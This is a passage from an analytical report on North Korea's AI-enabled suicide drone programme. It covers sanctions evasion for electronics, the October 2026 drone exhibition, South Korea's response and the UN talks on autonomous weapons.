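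38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* describes surviving North Korean soldiers who found that their jamming equipment worked poorly and took up shotguns against drones. They also moved in smaller groups and improved their camouflage. Hemmings adds that North Korean units began to pass information from reconnaissance drones directly to their artillery, which cut the time between spotting a target and firing from hours to minutes. CSIS expects that the soldiers' experience of operating drones and being targeted by them, along with their exposure to the Shahed, will influence the drones that North Korea builds.

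The troops who gained this experience were mostly infantry and special forces, and 38 North notes that aviation, logistics and artillery units reportedly did not gain combat experience there. Returning soldiers can tell engineers what a useful drone must do, such as keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but knowing how to fly a drone or hide from one does not teach them to write image-recognition software.

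Combat experience probably came too late to have much effect on the March drones. Kim had called for AI in August 2024, before the first soldiers left, and they reached the front only about three months before the test. Combat may have made the work more urgent, as Yang suggested, but it is more likely to have shaped the tactics and later models than the aircraft in KCNA's pictures.

### The UN arms embargo

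Any of this help would break UN sanctions, which forbid arms transfers both to and from North Korea. The Security Council built up the ban in three steps, each after a nuclear test:

| Resolution | Arms going to North Korea | Arms coming from North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | Bans major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and their spare parts | Bans the same items |
| 1874 (2009) | Extends the ban to all arms except small arms and light weapons | Extends the ban to all arms |
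| 2270 (2016) | Removes the exception for small arms | Ban on all arms continues |

The rules also cover "related materiel", as well as technical training, advice and assistance with making, maintaining or using weapons. Russia would therefore break them by delivering a finished drone, helping to set up a Geran factory or teaching North Korean soldiers to fly attack drones. North Korea's shipments of shells and missiles to Russia violate the rules.

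One 2017 Security Council resolution forbids states to give North Koreans work permits without approval from the Council's sanctions committee, and another from that year requires states to send home those already earning money abroad, with limited exceptions. According to the MSMT, Russia gets around these rules by classifying many workers as students.

The resolutions still bind every UN member, but the expert panel that investigated violations no longer exists. The MSMT can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate and does not cover every subject each year. Its second report, in October 2025, was about cyber operations and IT workers, and the September 2026 report was about labour. Neither topic required a new list of Russian weapons deliveries, so the absence of drones from these reports would mean less than their absence from the first.

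### Sources other than Russia

North Korea can buy electronics without Russian help. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined North Korean ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. According to the MSMT, the organisation found recently made foreign components that North Korea had acquired through distributors in other countries. A network that can supply missile parts can probably also supply a camera and a small processor for a drone.

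Russia itself depends on foreign drone parts. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* names China as the main country through which restricted components may be diverted, and Bondar and Errera found that Russia fits Gerans with commercial electronics from Chinese markets. If investigators ever find the same chip in a North Korean drone as in a Lancet, both countries may have bought it from the same kind of supplier. Russian markings, or software that matches a Russian drone's, would be much stronger evidence of Russian supply.

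By 38 North's dating, North Korea's drone programme was more than a decade old when the ammunition shipments to Russia began, so North Korea started it without a wartime deal with Russia. Russia may have since sped up the work or improved the results.

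## What it means for the spread of autonomous weapons

Photographs of North Korea's October 2026 exhibition show racks of small suicide drones, so it can probably build them in some quantity. It is much less certain whether it can build thousands and equip them with working target recognition.

### From the production plan to the party congress

Kim approved more production capacity in March 2025 and asked for it again that September. 38 North took the second order as a sign that at least some of the drones had passed initial development. On 10 October 2025 the army paraded launchers for them through Pyongyang. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) describes four trucks, each apparently carrying six rail-launched drones with small forewings. Twenty-four drones are a small force, and spectators could not tell whether these were complete, but the trucks suggest that the army intends to launch such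 drones in groups.

The ruling Workers' Party put AI weapons into its five-year defence plan at its Ninth Congress in February 2026. According to Xinhua's *DPRK wraps up major party congress featuring new five-year plan* (2026), the plan includes "various AI unmanned attack systems" along with intercontinental missiles and electronic warfare weapons. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) lists AI attack systems and drones as two separate items, so it is unclear whether the AI is meant for the drones. Neither report gives quantities or types. Kim promised to strengthen the nuclear force and deploy more missiles every year, but Xinhua's account has no such schedule for the AI systems. Official photographs of the parade that closed the congress showed no military hardware.

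This may be the long-term state plan for intelligent drones that Kim called for in March 2025, or the first part of it. Vu thinks the congress made it official policy for every branch of the armed forces to modernise with AI.

The army would also have to change how it fights. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, May 19, 2026* raises the possibility of dedicated drone units within existing brigades and divisions. It also notes that recent North Korean exercises still relied on large groups of infantry backed by massed armour and artillery, a method that drones have made untenable in Ukraine.

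### The exhibition of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Kim attended the opening of a drone exhibition in the Wonsan-Kalma tourist area on the east coast. *Kim Jong Un calls for 'absolute superiority' in drones* (Reddy, 2026) translates the exhibition's name as "Unmanned Aviation Technology Development-2026". South Korea's Unification Ministry said it was North Korea's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, according to AP's story on ABC News.

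In his speech, Kim called aiming for "absolute superiority" in drone technology "an indispensable option" (Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026)). He did not claim that North Korea had reached this goal. According to AP, he also announced steps to expand the field, but KCNA did not specify them.

The exhibits ranged from large reconnaissance drones to racks of small suicide drones, some similar to the American Switchblade 600, according to analysts cited in AsiaOne. The main new exhibit was a tailless, wing-shaped aircraft that the analysts took for a stealth drone. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza*, call it a "very aspirational" concept. The small drones are the more immediate concern because North Korea has flown several models and can make them cheaply.

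During the live demonstration, North Korea launched suicide drones, multipurpose drones and cruise missiles, and fired a 600-millimetre rocket launcher. A suicide drone struck a mock-up of a South Korean guard post, as Cho Chae-won (2026) reports in *무인기·600㎜ 방사포 과시… 北 자폭드론, 韓 모형 GP 때렸다*.

The reported strikes did not demonstrate autonomy, because a drone can hit a stationary guard post without AI. Xinhua, AP and Reuters did not mention any drone searching for a target or choosing among several.

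### Panghyon and the supply of electronics

The clearest physical evidence of expansion is at Panghyon, where North Korea develops its large drones. Builders started on seven new hangars there in July 2024 and had finished them by 28 March 2025, days after Kim's inspection. Each has an opening 40 metres wide, far wider than a suicide drone needs. CSIS concludes that the hangars suit the Saetbyol-4 and Saetbyol-9 and could support a test unit of 8 to 16 large drones.

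A few kilometres away, workers began redeveloping much of the Panghyon Aircraft Factory in the same month. The largest new building appears to be a fabrication hall, 225 metres long with a floor area of about 9,300 square metres. It still had no roof in June 2025 (38 North). If the hall is rectangular, it is about 41 metres wide, enough for a Saetbyol-4 with its 35-metre wingspan. Workers could also assemble small drones there, but CSIS believes that Panghyon now produces mainly large ones. CSIS also places drone production at an unidentified factory in the Pyongyang-Pyongsong area. It has no reliable output figures for either size.

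SI Analytics' *Additional Small Kamikaze Drone Launch Pads Installed for Large-Scale Demonstration* (2026) uses satellite images from August 2026 to identify new launch pads for small suicide drones at Panghyon's airfield. The company, which analyses satellite imagery, expects North Korea to set up mass production, but launch pads are evidence of test flights, not of a production line.

Bruce Bennett doubts that North Korea can get enough electronics under sanctions, Korea Daily reported. His doubt applies more to production than to research. Engineers can train recognition software on a few graphics processors and reuse them, but every suicide drone destroys its own camera and processor, so a smuggling network that can equip a laboratory may not be able to supply a factory.

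Still, the parts need not be advanced. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) reports that the Institute for National Security Strategy, a state-run think tank in Seoul, found that North Korea obtains export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. The institute named three chips that North Korea uses for AI development and military purposes: Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820. All are years old, and the Snapdragon is a smartphone processor. ISW doesn't connect the Snapdragon with drones, but a chip of that class can run simple image recognition. If North Korea can use old phone parts, sanctions probably make its drones more expensive and slower to build without firmly limiting how many it can make.

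### How the technology reaches a sanctioned state

Export controls work best on equipment that few companies make and that has few civilian uses. A small suicide drone contains little such equipment. 38 North's article on the army's adaptation to drone warfare mentions quadcopters already available inside North Korea and hardware that the country could easily import from allies. Software is even harder to control because programmers can copy public image-recognition code without a physical shipment that inspectors could stop.

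An ally can provide things the market does not, such as training and experience of how drones fail in combat. North Korea has had both from Russia, whether or not Russia has also helped it produce drones. North Korea's isolation therefore protects other countries less from its drones than it would from a weapon that depends on rare materials.

AI weapons appeal to poor states. 38 North sees AI as a natural fit for a government that has long looked for tools with a large effect relative to their cost, and GZERO Media describes it as another chance for North Korea to narrow the gap with stronger militaries. But cheap parts are not enough for reliable target selection, which also requires suitable training data and many tests against jamming, camouflage and moving vehicles. A state under sanctions cannot simply buy these.

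### Exports

North Korea might also pass such weapons on. On 23 December 2024, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff saw "some signs" that North Korea was moving to make suicide drones and supply them to Russia. An official added that the North had expressed an intention to provide them but gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea preparing for additional troop deployment, suicide drone supply to Russia*. The military thought North Korea wanted combat experience and a more modern conventional arsenal. Russia could have tested the drones against Ukrainian jamming, which North Korea cannot reproduce at home.

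No delivery of North Korean drones has become public since. Later reports of cooperation on drones mostly concern Russian help to North Korea or North Koreans working in Russian factories. A delivery in 2024 would have spread suicide drones but not necessarily autonomous weapons, because KCNA said at the time that the North's drones followed preset routes.

CSIS sees a limited export market for the large drones because most foreign buyers can get proven designs more easily and reliably elsewhere. Small drones might sell better to governments or armed groups that cannot buy from established suppliers, but North Korea would be competing with cheap commercial drones that buyers can fit with weapons. Any sale would also break the UN embargo.

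### South Korea's response

The third way autonomous weapons spread is through rivals, who respond whether or not North Korea's claim is true. On 21 September 2025, three days after the Kumsong test, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung wrote that with AI combat robots, autonomous drones and precise missiles, "even 50 soldiers can handle thousands of enemies". Korea Daily links the remark to Defense Innovation 4.0, a programme meant to use technology to make up for a shrinking supply of soldiers. South Korea is speeding up work on drone swarms, uncrewed ground vehicles and robotic sentries with AI navigation and target recognition. A military AI research centre is responsible for ensuring that South Korea's autonomous systems can match or surpass the North's.

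Much of the response is defensive. After earlier North Korean incursions, South Korea created a drone command and began to field radars, optical sensors and AI-assisted detection against small drones. It is also testing jammers and lasers. But jammers make piloted drones less useful, which may give North Korea another reason to develop drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

Procurement is a problem for South Korea too. Its military takes an average of 14.1 years to field a system after the decision to acquire it, ISW reports, while drone technology changes every year or two. In mid-2026 Yu Yong-weon, the lawmaker who had said the Kumsong drones had rudimentary AI, introduced a bill to speed up purchases of drones and similar weapons. It would let companies and research institutes propose a weapon before the military issues a formal requirement. The bill was at an early stage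 in July.

North Korea is only one cause of this. South Korea also has fewer young men to conscript, and Yu's proposal cites the war in Ukraine. But displays on one side can encourage the other. Park notes that South Korea's military held a drone technology show shortly before the North Korean exhibition. Even an unproven claim can add to the case for real weapons elsewhere. Bennett doubted that AI had played much part in flying the North Korean drones, but still recommended that South Korea and the United States develop autonomous drones to overwhelm the North's defences.

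### The UN talks

No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons, though the UN General Assembly has passed nonbinding resolutions on them. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with North Korea, Russia and Belarus against. North Korea voted against another resolution in 2025, as did Russia and the United States.

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. North Korea is not among its 128 parties. A group of government experts was mandated to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding.

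The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as AP reports in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

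North Korea had no vote there, and a new protocol would not bind it unless it joined. Russia is a party but could decline to accept a protocol. An agreement might still restrain South Korea and other states that accepted it, and it would give governments a common standard for judging North Korea's weapons.

### Why outsiders cannot easily verify autonomy

South Korea's military detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles on the day of the October exhibition without relying on KCNA. Radar can track a missile and a satellite can photograph a hangar, but neither can show whether a drone selects its own targets. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera and processor and differ only in software. Engineers could install a different program after an inspector had left, so even an accurate count of North Korea's drones would not reveal how many were autonomous.

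Observing a drone in combat can give some evidence of how autonomous it is. If it keeps following a moving vehicle while a jammer blocks its radio link, software on board is probably steering it, unless it trails a fibre-optic cable to its pilot. This would not show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle. Someone with access to the code could learn what the drone is able to do, but not how soldiers use it. One unit might have a person approve each target, while another might let the same software attack without approval.

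38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes the country's AI capabilities as extremely difficult to assess because of its isolation and the sanctions against it. North Korea is so secretive that outsiders know nothing about the guidance systems of even the large drones that state television has filmed in flight.

Because of this uncertainty, the March 2025 announcement supports two readings. One is that autonomous weapons are reaching poor and isolated states. North Korea has airframes, launchers and access to ordinary chips, and public code could supply much of the software. If a country under some of the world's strictest sanctions can get this far, many others can too. Waiting for proof would also be risky, since the proof might come only in a war.

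On the other reading, the announcement shows little beyond intent. KCNA mentioned AI only briefly and published no evidence that it worked. CSIS treats the claim as "a forward-leaning statement" or an indication of where the programme is heading. Governments that repeat it as fact may make North Korea appear stronger than it is and may use an unmeasured threat to justify their own programmes.

The first reading is convincing for suicide drones, which North Korea has clearly acquired, and for the ingredients of simple onboard recognition. The second reading fits the evidence better for autonomous weapons in the strict sense. North Korea's intent still matters, because the state has written it into a five-year plan and is expanding its factories.

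### The risk of accidental war

Vu argues that military AI could draw North Korea into an unintended nuclear war. North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first and, in his account, has given field commanders some advance authority to launch them. It might want AI to retaliate if an attack killed or cut off the leadership. But software with poor training data could mistake a temporary loss of communications for such an attack, or a harmless object in the sky for a missile. Faster decisions would leave people less time to notice the error. The data centres the system depended on could also become targets, and North Korea might answer even a limited attack on them with nuclear weapons.

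Vu warns about what could happen if North Korea gave AI a role in nuclear launches, but does not claim that it has done so. He wants any future arms control agreement to specify how North Korea will ensure that AI never has sole authority to launch. A small drone with an image tracker is very different from a nuclear launch system that uses AI.

Attack drones could still add to the danger near the border. A drone that picked the wrong target might kill South Korean soldiers without an order from Pyongyang, and Seoul would have no quick way to tell an error from a deliberate strike. The two governments already dispute responsibility for injuries from simpler weapons. After mine explosions wounded three South Korean soldiers at the border in September 2026, Seoul accused North Korea of laying the mines, and Pyongyang denied it.

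An expert who spoke anonymously to The Washington Times in March 2025 was more hopeful about the other equipment Kim had inspected. North Korea's spying in the South had declined, the expert said, so better surveillance could fill the gaps in its intelligence and reassure its leaders that no attack was coming. The argument is reasonable for the early-warning aircraft and the Saetbyol-4, although the same sensors could also help North Korea find targets. It does not apply to suicide drones, which are built to destroy targets and give leaders no comparable warning of an attack.
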